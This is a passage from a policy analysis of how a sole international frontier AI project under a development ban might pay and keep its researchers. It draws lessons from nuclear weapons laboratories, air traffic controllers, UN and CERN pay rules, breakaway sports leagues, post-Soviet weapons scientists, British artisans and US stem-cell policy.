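Nuclear weapons laboratories resemble the proposed AI project more closely, because the law forbids anyone else to do the work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government control of nuclear weapons. Contractors run the laboratories, but a physicist who can design a bomb cannot lawfully do so for any other company.

Many of the scientists left as soon as the war ended. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, shrank from more than 3,000 staff to around 1,000. Robert Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945, Hans Bethe returned to Cornell University, and Enrico Fermi went to the University of Chicago. They had interrupted academic careers for an emergency, and universities were eager to have them back. Some who left remained available to the government, including Bethe, who later returned to help with the hydrogen bomb.

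Universities could offer these physicists the most interesting open problems in their field. AI researchers who joined the project out of a sense of emergency might also leave in large numbers, unless the ban covered university research too.

Fifty years later, Congress worried that the laboratories would lose their expertise, because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons and the people who had designed them were ageing. It set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), known as the Chiles Commission after its chairman, Admiral Henry Chiles. The commission received 5,733 replies to a staff survey and spoke to more than 1,000 people in small groups.

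The Department of Energy controlled pay through "Appendix A", a section of each laboratory's contract that limited personnel costs. Among other organisations doing similar work, including defence companies and university laboratories, the commission found none where the government had so much control. Managers sometimes had to ask the department to approve individual cases. Meanwhile, starting salaries for computer science graduates had risen by 12 per cent in a year. The commission recommended letting contractors set competitive salaries and benefits themselves, particularly for staff with critical skills.

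Despite these limits, few people resigned. Excluding retirements and layoffs, about 2 per cent of staff left Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, in 1998. Even among staff under 35, the rate was below 4 per cent. By comparison, about 19 per cent of Meta's research scientists left in the year to August 2026. The commission attributed the low rates partly to an older, settled workforce. Staff listed job security, challenging work and benefits as the most important features of their jobs.

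Several sites in the weapons programme had more trouble keeping staff in information technology and materials science, where other employers were competing for them, and some gave those groups special pay rises. The Roy model predicts this under a fairly flat pay scale, because programmers had many other places to work while specialists in nuclear explosives at the same site had few. An AI project with a single salary scale would probably have the same trouble keeping its programmers and mathematicians.

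Most of the expertise, however, disappeared because the government needed fewer weapons workers after the Cold War, so managers offered early retirement and almost stopped hiring. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left them. At Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, 60 people joined the weapons programme and more than 1,200 left. These departures reveal little about how workers respond to pay, but they do show how expertise is lost when a sole employer stops recruiting, since no other company is training the next generation.

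By 1998, 22 of Livermore's 56 weapons designers were over 50 and only three were under 35. A new designer needed at least five years of work alongside experienced colleagues. Managers across the weapons programme identified 43 "fragile" skills that too few people still had, such as installing measuring instruments for weapons tests. The end of nuclear testing had also removed the best way to check whether new designers were any good. A project like MAGIC might lose skills in the same way during a long safety pause.

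The commission thought the country had enough suitable graduates. It estimated that the weapons programme needed about 500 new specialists a year, while more than 140,000 US citizens and permanent residents earned degrees in relevant subjects. Recruitment was difficult because the programme had to compete for the best graduates, and many students no longer knew that the laboratories existed. While recruits waited for security clearance, managers often gave them unclassified work, sometimes in a field unrelated to the job they had accepted, which discouraged them. An international AI project would have to agree on clearances with several governments, which could make the wait longer.

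The commission recommended a small reserve of former staff who would keep their clearances, return for a week or two each year to do real work, and be paid for being available. The reserve was meant to let the programme expand quickly in an emergency. A frontier AI project could use the same arrangement to give former researchers some legal income from their old skill. Regular contact would also make the project more likely to notice if one of them had taken a job with an unsanctioned effort.

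The laboratories seem to have recovered somewhat. In its 2005 report *National Nuclear Security Administration*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged their recruitment and retention generally effective, although security clearances were still slow. In 2012 GAO found that every site was trying to keep its pay and benefits competitive, and that skills in underground testing were especially hard to preserve.

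DOE (2025), a Department of Energy budget document, puts the weapons complex's contractor workforce at about 65,500, mostly at the eight sites that the Chiles Commission studied. Those sites employed 47,400 people in 1998. Some of the increase may be an accounting change, because the agency in charge took over 13,000 people in a transfer. Only some of the workforce are weapons scientists, so the total does not show whether there are enough designers. GAO has found that the agency did not fully assess the funding its science and engineering workforce needs.

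Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that the number of government staff supervising the contractors fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, while the agency's workload was the largest since the Cold War. The cut is not necessarily harmful, because the Chiles Commission had complained of too many supervisors with overlapping duties. But an AI project would also need enough technically competent people to oversee its contractors.

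The United States has also kept two laboratories that design nuclear explosives. Livermore opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and the two competed strongly during the Cold War. Now that the country no longer tests nuclear weapons, each independently checks the other's judgements. A designer who dislikes one laboratory can apply to the other.

Having two laboratories did not necessarily create much competition over pay. In 1999 the University of California ran both, and the Department of Energy limited personnel costs at both. An AI project could copy this arrangement and get independent safety checks without giving researchers more bargaining power.

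The weapons laboratories' low resignation rates may not carry over to AI. Private companies have never paid people millions of dollars a year to design nuclear weapons, so nobody took a large pay cut to leave such a job for Los Alamos. The first staff of an AI project would remember what private AI labs had paid them, and many would have enough savings to leave. Later recruits, who had never worked at a competing lab, might behave more like weapons designers.

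### Air traffic controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a US government agency, employs most of the country's civilian air traffic controllers. Others work for the armed forces or for companies that run small airport towers, which do not handle the busiest traffic. Skill at keeping dozens of aircraft apart on a radar screen is worth little outside the profession.

In 1981 air traffic controllers were on the federal pay scale, and federal law banned them from striking. Their union asked for a raise of $10,000 a year, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. Members overwhelmingly rejected the government's offer, and on 3 August about 13,000 of them went on strike. They expected the government to give in because it couldn't quickly replace them.

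President Ronald Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return to work, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out and barred them from working for the FAA again. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike kept a reduced number of flights running. The union lost its legal right to represent controllers in October 1981. President Bill Clinton lifted the rehiring ban in 1993, but by then most of the dismissed controllers had moved on to other careers.

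The government won, but the FAA, which first expected to rebuild its workforce in two years, took closer to ten. Airlines had to accept limits on flights, and the remaining controllers worked long hours while also training recruits. The strikers had been right that they were hard to replace, but they had underestimated how much disruption the government would accept to avoid rewarding an illegal strike.

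The earlier example of a sole AI employer illustrates this mutual dependence. Each researcher has a marginal product of $3 million a year and earns $1.8 million. Suppose the project dismisses one and hires a beginner at the same salary, and the beginner's output rises steadily from zero to $3 million a year over five years. The project loses $7.5 million of output over that period. If the dismissed researcher's best legal job pays $500,000 a year, they lose $6.5 million of pay over the same five years. If the beginner could learn the job in one year, the project would lose only $1.5 million. A sole employer therefore has more to lose in a dispute when a skill takes longer to learn, even if its staff have poor alternatives.

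A later dispute over pay more closely resembles a monopsonist's pay cut. In 2006 the FAA imposed new terms that froze many controllers' pay and cut pay scales for recruits by about 30 per cent. Experienced controllers then retired in greater numbers than the agency had forecast, and a new contract in 2009 reversed much of the change. Pay was not the only cause of the retirements. A wave of them was due anyway, because the controllers hired to replace the 1981 strikers were becoming eligible to retire.

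In 2025 the FAA was still about 3,500 controllers short of its target. Low pay doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the median controller earned about $145,000 in 2024 and the FAA usually gets far more applicants than it can train. New controllers generally need two to three years of training, and many fail. The FAA hires most beginners before they turn 31, and controllers must normally retire at 56. When training stops for a year, as it did in parts of the system during the Covid pandemic, the FAA cannot immediately fill the gap by raising salaries.

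The shortage gives small groups of controllers considerable power. In January 2019, when controllers were working without pay during a budget dispute, about ten absences at two centres helped to briefly halt flights into New York's LaGuardia Airport. Politicians ended the dispute the same day, though they were also under pressure for other reasons. During another budget dispute in autumn 2025, absences rose again and the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports.

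An AI project would probably be less vulnerable to a sudden strike than air traffic control. Passengers notice within hours if controllers do not come to work, but a training run could wait a month with little public inconvenience. The delay would do more harm if the project were racing a hidden rival. However, dismissed controllers had almost no other employers who could use their skills, whereas dismissed AI researchers could join trading firms, AI companies below the threshold or an unsanctioned effort. A government that fired striking researchers, as Reagan fired striking controllers in 1981, would supply recruits to the efforts it most wanted to prevent.

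### Pay at the United Nations and CERN

Unlike baseball clubs and US agencies, which could look at wages in their own country, an international organisation also has to decide which country's wages to use. The United Nations follows the Noblemaire principle, which dates from a League of Nations committee led by Georges Noblemaire in 1921. Professional staff in the same grade receive the same base salary whatever their nationality, and the UN sets it high enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid national civil service. It then adds an adjustment for the local cost of living.

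For many years the UN has used the US federal civil service as the reference for its professional staff's pay. The General Assembly aims to keep that pay 10 to 20 per cent above that of comparable American officials, after tax and cost-of-living differences, partly to compensate staff for working abroad. In 2025 the highest salary for a career member of the US Senior Executive Service, the top layer of federal managers, was $225,700. Adding 20 per cent gives about $271,000. A salary worth 20 per cent more after tax would be somewhat higher, because high earners pay more tax on each extra dollar.

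An AI project that applied the same rule would therefore offer its senior researchers $271,000, less than a quarter of Anthropic's average cost per employee. Base salaries are a more cautious comparison, but Anthropic pays its reinforcement-learning researchers base salaries of up to $500,000, nearly twice as much. The project's offer would not compete with a trading firm's offer to a new PhD either.

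The rule would affect nationalities differently. A researcher from a country where universities pay $40,000 a year might find $271,000 extremely attractive, while an American with an offer from a trading firm would have to take a large pay cut. The Noblemaire principle is meant to prevent that imbalance, but it works only if the national civil service competes seriously for the people the organisation needs, and in frontier AI the competitors are private companies.

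CERN reviews its pay and employment conditions every five years to check that it can still recruit and keep highly competent staff from all its member states. As part of the review, CERN compares its salaries with those in the markets where it recruits. Between reviews, it makes smaller yearly adjustments, mainly for changes in prices and pay.

This rule comes closer to the needs of an AI project because it starts from recruitment. But if the project reviewed pay only every five years, as CERN does, its pay could fall far behind between reviews, as pay at American veterans' hospitals in San Francisco did under their national scale. The project would need a review every year, or permission to raise pay for particular skills when people started to leave.

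A ban would also lower the salaries recommended by a market review. While several AI labs exist, the recommended salaries would be close to theirs. Once the labs had closed their frontier teams, the review could use only trading firms, universities and below-threshold AI companies for comparison, and its recommendations would be much lower. The project could therefore end up paying a monopsonist's low salaries by following a fair procedure, without anyone deciding to exploit its staff.

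CERN does not need to match the technology industry's highest salaries to attract physicists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* credits it with attracting 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists. Most scientists who use CERN's equipment are still paid by universities and institutes in their own countries, so they don't have to accept its salary scale. CERN also has no competition from companies running particle colliders for profit. An AI project might likewise get some outside help by lending computing power to university researchers, but strict secrecy would make it difficult to bring them in, and the project would still have to pay its permanent staff.

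### Freedom from the European Commission's pay rules

RAISE is a planned European organisation for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the costing for a European institute, argues that RAISE should be independent of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The think tank says independence would let RAISE offer "competitive wages", form partnerships more flexibly and avoid bureaucracy that has slowed other EU research programmes.

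The Commission's most senior permanent officials, the directors-general, have basic salaries of roughly €300,000 a year, and other officials earn less. An institute on the ordinary pay scale could not pay even its director the €500,000 that the European costing assumed as an average, and it would be hard to justify paying a junior engineer more than the head of a Commission department.

Independence may not be enough to allow high salaries, however. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a "joint undertaking", a legal form that the EU uses for partnerships with industry and member states. Existing joint undertakings, such as the one that buys European supercomputers, generally employ their own staff under the EU's standard employment rules. The institute would need an explicit exemption from those rules, or a separate company or foundation to employ its staff. The member states would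 also have to keep supporting high salaries after newspapers published them.

Reddel and Pataki, two of the think tank's staff, worry in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a public project could easily lose the competition for talent. As another way to attract people, they suggest first hiring a few respected scientists whom others want to work with, as the UK and US AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. These hires showed that some prominent researchers will accept a government job while private labs are still hiring. But the institutes were small and needed dozens of such people, not thousands.

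## Case histories of recruiters outside the rules

For most of the reserve clause's history, baseball clubs could hold down pay because no other league was bidding for their players. In some other occupations, a new employer has defied the established employer's contracts or the law to offer workers far more. People who accepted risked being banned from their profession, losing their property or going to prison. Rival sports leagues are the easiest cases to study because joining one was legal and newspapers covered the signings.

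### Hockey players who changed leagues

The World Hockey Association (WHA) began play in North America in October 1972 with 12 clubs. The National Hockey League (NHL) had 16, and its contracts contained a reserve clause like baseball's. To show that it was serious, the WHA pursued Bobby Hull, the star of the Chicago club. He joined the Winnipeg Jets on a ten-year contract worth about $2.7 million, $1 million of it in advance. All the new clubs helped pay the $1 million because they expected other players to follow him. In the first season 67 NHL players, about a fifth of the league's total, moved to the WHA.

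The NHL first tried to punish them. It went to court to enforce the reserve clause, which kept Hull off the ice for the first weeks of the season. He also missed that autumn's series against the Soviet Union because only NHL players could represent Canada. In November a federal judge in Philadelphia, A. Leon Higginbotham, stopped the league from using the clause to hold players whose contracts had expired.

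NHL clubs also raised pay. The New York Rangers gave Brad Park about $200,000 a year to keep him from joining the WHA's Cleveland club. By commonly quoted figures, the average NHL salary rose from under $30,000 before the WHA existed to more than $90,000 in the late 1970s, while American consumer prices rose by about half. Some of the increase probably came from a shortage of players, since the number of major clubs doubled from 14 to 28 in 1972. The competition ended in 1979, when four WHA clubs joined the NHL and the others closed.

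Most players who gained from the WHA never joined it. An unsanctioned AI effort could also raise pay at the project, but only if researchers could use its offers to bargain. Park could tell the Rangers what Cleveland had offered him, but a researcher who told the project about an offer from a hidden effort would invite an investigation. An offer from an open effort abroad would be more useful for bargaining.

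### Golfers and Saudi money

LIV Golf had far more money than the WHA. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund financed it as a rival to the PGA Tour, the main American circuit, and it held its first tournament in June 2022. PGA Tour players depend mostly on prize money and sponsors, but LIV offered guaranteed contracts, which attracted dozens of stars, according to TimesLIVE's *LIV Golf seeks backers as Saudi Arabia’s PIF confirms exit* (2026). EssentiallySports' *With Saudi Lifeline Gone, LIV Golf Is Ready to Take Radical Steps* puts the biggest signing payments at an estimated $300 million for Jon Rahm and $200 million for Phil Mickelson, though these figures are hard to confirm.

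The PGA Tour suspended members who played for LIV and raised pay for those who stayed. Prize money at its Players Championship rose from $15 million in 2021 to $25 million in 2023. In 2024 the Tour took money from private investors and granted players about $930 million of shares in its new commercial company, most of it to 36 leading players. The shares vest over several years, so they work as deferred pay.

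CBS Sports' *Saudi Arabia to pull LIV Golf funding after 2026 season* reports that LIV was losing an estimated $500 million to $600 million a year. In April 2026 the Saudi fund announced that it would stop paying after that season. It had spent more than $5 billion, or about $20 million per player per season for roughly 50 players over five seasons, though the money also covered tournaments and staff. BC Partners, an investment firm, then pledged $300 million for a new version of the league that would give players shares instead of huge contracts. More than 30 players signed, but about 10 missed an October deadline and the firm withdrew, according to Boston 25 News' *LIV Golf Tour officially shutting down* (2026). LIV announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing. Rahm gave up about $100 million by leaving, according to CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head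 for exits*.

Earlier that year the PGA Tour had offered several LIV stars a quick way back. Brooks Koepka accepted, agreeing to donate $5 million to charity, receive no new shares for five years and forgo the season-end bonus in his first year (Kalland, *LIV Golf closes its doors*). Rahm, Bryson DeChambeau and Cameron Smith reportedly refused. Now that LIV has closed, they have little to bargain with. The tour's chief executive, Brian Rolapp, said on 16 November that he had no plans to repeat the offer, according to Reuters' *PGA Tour not planning return program for ex-LIV players, CEO says* (2026). The tour ordinarily suspends players for one year after their last LIV event. Europe's main tour has offered some LIV players, but not others, a way back (ABC News' *LIV players offered a European tour lifeline* (2026)).

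An AI project would have to make a similar decision about staff who had joined an unsanctioned effort and wanted to return. Taking them back would weaken the effort and might reveal what it was doing. But researchers who expected forgiveness would have less to fear from joining. An offer like Koepka's, which is open only briefly and expensive to accept, reduces this problem, but only if people believe the project won't make a better one later.

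Hull's advance and LIV's guaranteed contracts also suggest that recruits to a risky employer want their money early. A researcher could not sue a hidden AI lab for unpaid wages, and a state backer might lose interest, as the Saudi fund did. Such a lab would therefore struggle to recruit with deferred pay and would probably have to offer more cash in advance.

### Russian weapons scientists after 1991

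When the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of weapons specialists lost most of their income. By 1992, senior scientists were earning less than $50 a month. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) recounts that in 1998 Iranian recruiters were offering former biological weapons researchers $5,000 a month. That is roughly 100 times the 1992 salary, a far larger multiple than any offer in hockey, although the two figures are six years apart.

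Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. They report in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that one-fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state (North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq).

Half the sample had received Western research grants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarises a 2004 talk in which Ball gave more detail. Among grant recipients, 12 per cent would consider moving to one of these countries, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Those figures imply 18.5 per cent for the whole sample, below the 21 per cent Ball gave. Older scientists, women and those living near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing as those who had not.

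The comparison does not prove that grants kept people at home. Scientists who won them may already have had better reputations and prospects in the West, and most of those without grants had never applied. However, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a conference paper on the same survey, finds that Russian grants made no difference, which is hard to explain if the grants simply went to better scientists. Western grants may have paid more, or the contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered. The survey also missed many of the nuclear weapons scientists who most worried Western governments, because the atomic energy ministry refused to let its institutes take part. The programme that Ball and Gerber were evaluating paid for the survey.

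Very few people are known to have gone. Schweitzer reports that the mass departure journalists predicted in 1992 never happened and that few specialists sold secrets. Tens of thousands left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russia. Physicists at one Moscow institute, who were ready to repair video recorders for a living, said they had turned down approaches from the Middle East.

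The clearest attempt by a group involved specialists from a missile centre in the Urals that was losing its budget. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* reports that Russian security officials stopped more than 60 of them at a Moscow airport in October 1992 as they were about to leave for North Korea. The news site IOL, which dates the arrests to 1993, reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the group did reach North Korea and gave technical advice. The recruitment may therefore have partly succeeded even though the authorities had discovered it.

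Nobody knows the total. A spokesman for the atomic energy ministry told The Moscow Times that not one specialist with nuclear weapons secrets had left the country, but the ministry had an obvious interest in saying so. About 300 former biological weapons scientists emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the number who went to countries with suspected weapons programmes is unknown. Schweitzer guesses that in 1996 several hundred Russian researchers of all kinds were working in such countries on contracts longer than three months.

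Schweitzer also estimates that 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that these governments might want. If a fifth were willing to go, as in the survey, that would be 12,000 people. Even if all of the several hundred had been weapons specialists, they would be only a few per cent of the willing. The calculation is rough because the survey covered different scientists, but it suggests that recruitment was not limited by a lack of willing specialists. Recruiters may have wanted only a few people, and many of those willing probably never received an offer.

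Some of the willing scientists may also have been waiting for things to improve. Schweitzer writes that in the early 1990s almost everyone, including the scientists, expected the crisis to last only a few years. By 1999 that hope had gone, and their institutes were becoming less particular about who paid them. AI researchers might also wait out a short ban. But Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades, and few people would wait that long to return to their profession.

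Counts of emigrants also miss knowledge that spreads without emigration. Parrish and Robinson (2000) note that concern had shifted from emigrating scientists to Russian institutions that trained foreigners in weapons technology. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course of this kind for Iranian students at a university in St Petersburg. Under a ban on frontier development that left research open, an AI specialist could likewise teach foreign students without breaking any law.

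In the early 1990s, officials in Washington worried about only 500 people: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists. Schweitzer considers this number far too low, because most of the countries concerned already had scientists to lead their programmes and needed engineers and technicians who had made real weapons work. Governments could repeat this mistake if they watched only the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier AI.

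### Paying specialists to stay in lawful work

The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan, and a sister centre followed in Ukraine. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects through their institutes, their government approved the proposals, and the funders chose among them. A project qualified for American money only if at least half of its scientists were former senior weapons specialists. The centres paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, so the money did not pass through institutes that were short of cash.

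GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Full-time, that comes to about $450 a month, less than a tenth of the reported Iranian offers. If the programme worked, it did so without matching those offers, presumably because most scientists already had strong reasons to refuse.

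About 6,500 of the former Soviet Union's estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists took part in American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of the participants worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, and auditors could not check what they did for the rest of the year. Four military institutes for biological research never submitted a proposal, so the projects did not reach some of the most worrying scientists.

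Better evidence that small payments can keep people in research comes from a private programme. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to any Soviet scientist in basic research who applied and had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. More than 26,000 scientists received the grant, at a total cost of about $13 million. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compares people just above and just below the publication limit, who should otherwise have been very similar. The grant doubled publications and kept people from leaving science, particularly outside Moscow. The published version (Ganguli, 2017) also finds long-lasting effects.

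The individual grants seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists seems to have increased it, probably because people who kept publishing could get a job abroad more easily. A programme for former AI researchers could have the same problem if it kept their frontier skills up to date. Supporting research on medical or scientific applications instead would make the researchers less attractive to an unsanctioned effort over time, though some would find that work less interesting.

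Critics also accused these programmes of maintaining the institutions they were meant to replace. In Lincoln Daily News (2011), one critic argues that the Moscow centre's support for weapons institutes probably undid whatever good it did, while its director, Adriaan van der Meer, credits it with creating a civilian research community almost from nothing. The US Department of Energy claimed that its parallel programme had created 2,700 long-term private jobs. Auditors found the figure unreliable because the department had not checked it, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). A critic quoted in the same article complained that the money had also funded a younger generation of weapons scientists.

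Schweitzer, who first ran the Moscow centre, describes its weaknesses in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* but argues that it helped prevent the spread of weapons. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. The host country's consent would be equally important for an AI programme, since a government that wanted to keep its researchers available for secret work could refuse to nominate them.

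AI researchers would cost much more than Soviet scientists did. Paying 2,000 of them $400,000 a year each, roughly what a trading firm might offer, would cost $800 million a year, the same as 20,000 chips at the earlier price of $40,000. Governments enforcing a worldwide ban could afford that. But many recipients would have found lawful jobs anyway, and they would be hard to identify in advance.

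### Artisans forbidden to leave Britain

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to keep its industrial methods from spreading by banning skilled workers from taking jobs abroad. Under a law of 1719, anyone who recruited an artisan for foreign work faced a fine of £100 and three months in prison. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each person recruited. Artisans who ignored an official order to return within six months could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. Separate laws banned the export of many machines.

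Foreign employers offered high wages, posts as foremen, bounties or a share of a business. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run water-powered cotton mills in Derbyshire, sailed for the United States in 1789 after hearing that American states were paying rewards for textile machinery. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant who had bought machines that did not work properly, gave him a half share in a spinning business. Slater had brought no drawings, but with the help of local craftsmen he rebuilt the English machinery from memory and had it running by the end of 1790.

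The law was difficult to enforce because officials had to show that a passenger was a skilled worker who meant to practise the trade abroad, and a spinner looked like any other traveller. The historian David Landes quotes an estimate that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. Others had gone to America. In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard so much evidence of evasion that Parliament lifted the ban on emigration. The restrictions on machinery lasted until 1843.

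David Jeremy's 1977 article *Damming the Flood* examined how officials applied both sets of laws from 1780 onwards and judged the laws largely ineffective. Foreign manufacturers got the workers and often the machines. The delay the laws caused is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how many artisans would have left without a ban. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, since a mill also needed capital, mechanics and trained workers.

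Slater's success would be difficult to repeat in AI. Craftsmen in Rhode Island could build a spinning frame out of wood and iron once he had told them how. A researcher who remembers how to train a frontier model can't get local engineers to build advanced AI chips, which only a few factories make. But the researcher can still carry the training methods abroad, and a customs officer would find them as hard to detect as Slater's.

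### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The government would pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could lawfully use newer lines if they found other money, but they needed separate equipment for that work because they could not use anything a federal grant had paid for.

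Newspapers warned that American scientists would leave. Roger Pedersen, whose departure is the best known, announced shortly before the decision that he was moving from the University of California, San Francisco, to the University of Cambridge. In 2006 Aaron Levine, who studies science policy, reported that American stem-cell scientists were more likely to receive job offers from abroad than biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. This shows foreign demand for them, but not that many accepted.

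In their 2012 article *Growing Stem Cells*, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to measure the decision's effect on research. They estimate that American output after the decision was 35 to 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from researchers at elite American universities and those with partners abroad. Elite universities could probably raise private money and pay for separate laboratories more easily than other universities.

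So most of the adjustment seems to have happened without people moving abroad. Some researchers gained access to the work through foreign colleagues. Others probably changed topic or never entered the field, but these last two groups can't be separated using a count of papers. Researchers also had reason to stay, because California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004 and President Barack Obama lifted the funding limit in 2009. A criminal ban on frontier AI would rule out private funding at home, so more people might leave than in this case. It could also make collaboration with a foreign frontier lab a crime, as the MIRI draft would.

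### What made people go

| Case | Offer | Penalty and chance of discovery | Equipment | Open haven | Number who went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHA | $2.7m over ten years for Hull | Lawsuits; everyone knew who had left | Ordinary rinks | Legal at home | 67 in the first season |
| LIV Golf | Up to an estimated $300m | Suspension; everyone knew | Ordinary courses | Legal at home | Dozens |
| Russian scientists | $5,000 a month, against salaries once under $50 | Security services might stop them; uneven | The recruiting state had to supply it | Iran, North Korea and others | Few confirmed |
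| British artisans | Higher wages or a share of a business | Prison for recruiters, loss of property for artisans; low | Local craftsmen could build it | United States, France and others | Thousands |
| Stem-cell scientists | No large pay gap known | None for leaving | Available abroad | Britain, Singapore and others | A few well-known cases |

Russian scientists received by far the largest offers relative to their pay, yet few are known to have accepted, while British artisans left in much larger numbers for more modest gains. The destinations are a plausible reason for the difference. An artisan in Rhode Island or Normandy could live openly, practise his trade and perhaps own a mill. Schweitzer thinks Russian scientists were put off because biology was unsophisticated in most of the countries to Russia's south. Moving there could also have ended their hopes of working in the West.

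The Russians also had moral reasons to refuse. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which uses the same survey of 602 scientists, finds that most accepted some responsibility for how others used their work, though younger scientists were less likely to. Many frontier AI researchers are young, but they may have thought more about the dangers of their field than the average Russian chemist had. The five cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to separate the effect of morals from that of money, detection or the quality of life abroad.

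If a prosperous country with plenty of chips stayed outside the agreement, AI researchers' situation would be closer to that of the artisans, because they could work there openly with good colleagues and equipment. If every such country joined, only hidden groups and isolated states would still be recruiting. The researchers' situation would then be closer to that of the Russians, though they would have far better legal alternatives than the Russians had.

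Inspectors would be more likely to discover an illegal employer through its equipment than by following its staff. Published studies of verification generally describe large computing facilities as difficult to hide, and a conversation between two researchers leaves much less evidence than a data centre does. Scher and colleagues would look for chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. To check on research, they would rely more on interviews and whistleblowers.

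### Whether chip controls make illegal hiring pointless

Some people might argue that governments need not worry much about recruitment because, as Scher and colleagues point out, frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. If governments know where the chips are and how they are being used, an illegal employer could hire the best researchers in the world and still lack the chips to train a model. By contrast, the Soviet biologists whom Iran approached could do useful work in a modest laboratory, and the golfers needed only a golf course. On this view, the project could cut pay and let people leave without much danger.

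Better methods weaken this argument, because they let a small number of chips do more. Suppose the legal project keeps its methods secret, and a former employee takes two years of its progress to a hidden group with 1,000 chips. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the group could do work that would otherwise take 9,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the extra 8,000 would cost $320 million, and the controls would stop the group from buying them. So chip controls could reduce the number of illegal employers while raising what each would pay for a researcher with the right knowledge.

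This example probably exaggerates what one person could bring. Progress comes from many people's work, and a method that helps a cluster of 100,000 chips may do little for a cluster of 1,000. Even 9,000 chips would not match a very large project. But combining secrecy with continued research does create a danger. Each year the project's staff would know more that outsiders did not, so an illegal employer would gain more by hiring a staff member. If the project paused research for safety reasons, as MAGIC might, that advantage would stop growing.

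The project could respond by keeping its most efficient methods within a small group and paying that group enough to stay. It could also require governments to lower the training threshold as methods improved, but that would bring more chips and ordinary businesses under inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

Countries outside the agreement pose a different problem, because they can work openly and do not need to hide their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. A competitor that hired people from the closed American and Chinese labs might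 get there sooner.

Export controls would slow such a country but would not remove the chips it already had. The coalition could add sanctions, and the MIRI draft allows it to disrupt dangerous development if other measures fail. Scher and colleagues think American and Chinese influence would bring nearly all other states into the agreement, partly through offers of security and access to AI infrastructure. If so, the problem would be confined to a few countries. But they warn that as an agreement is delayed, chips may spread more widely and become easier to make.

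Chip controls therefore seem likely to stop most private groups from making good use of the people they hire, but to protect much less against a non-member state that already has large data centres. Skilled staff could be the main thing such a state lacks, so money spent on keeping researchers in lawful work would be most useful where chip controls are weakest. Governments could start with the researchers most likely to move there, including that state's citizens who lose their jobs, and perhaps their visas, when the other labs close.
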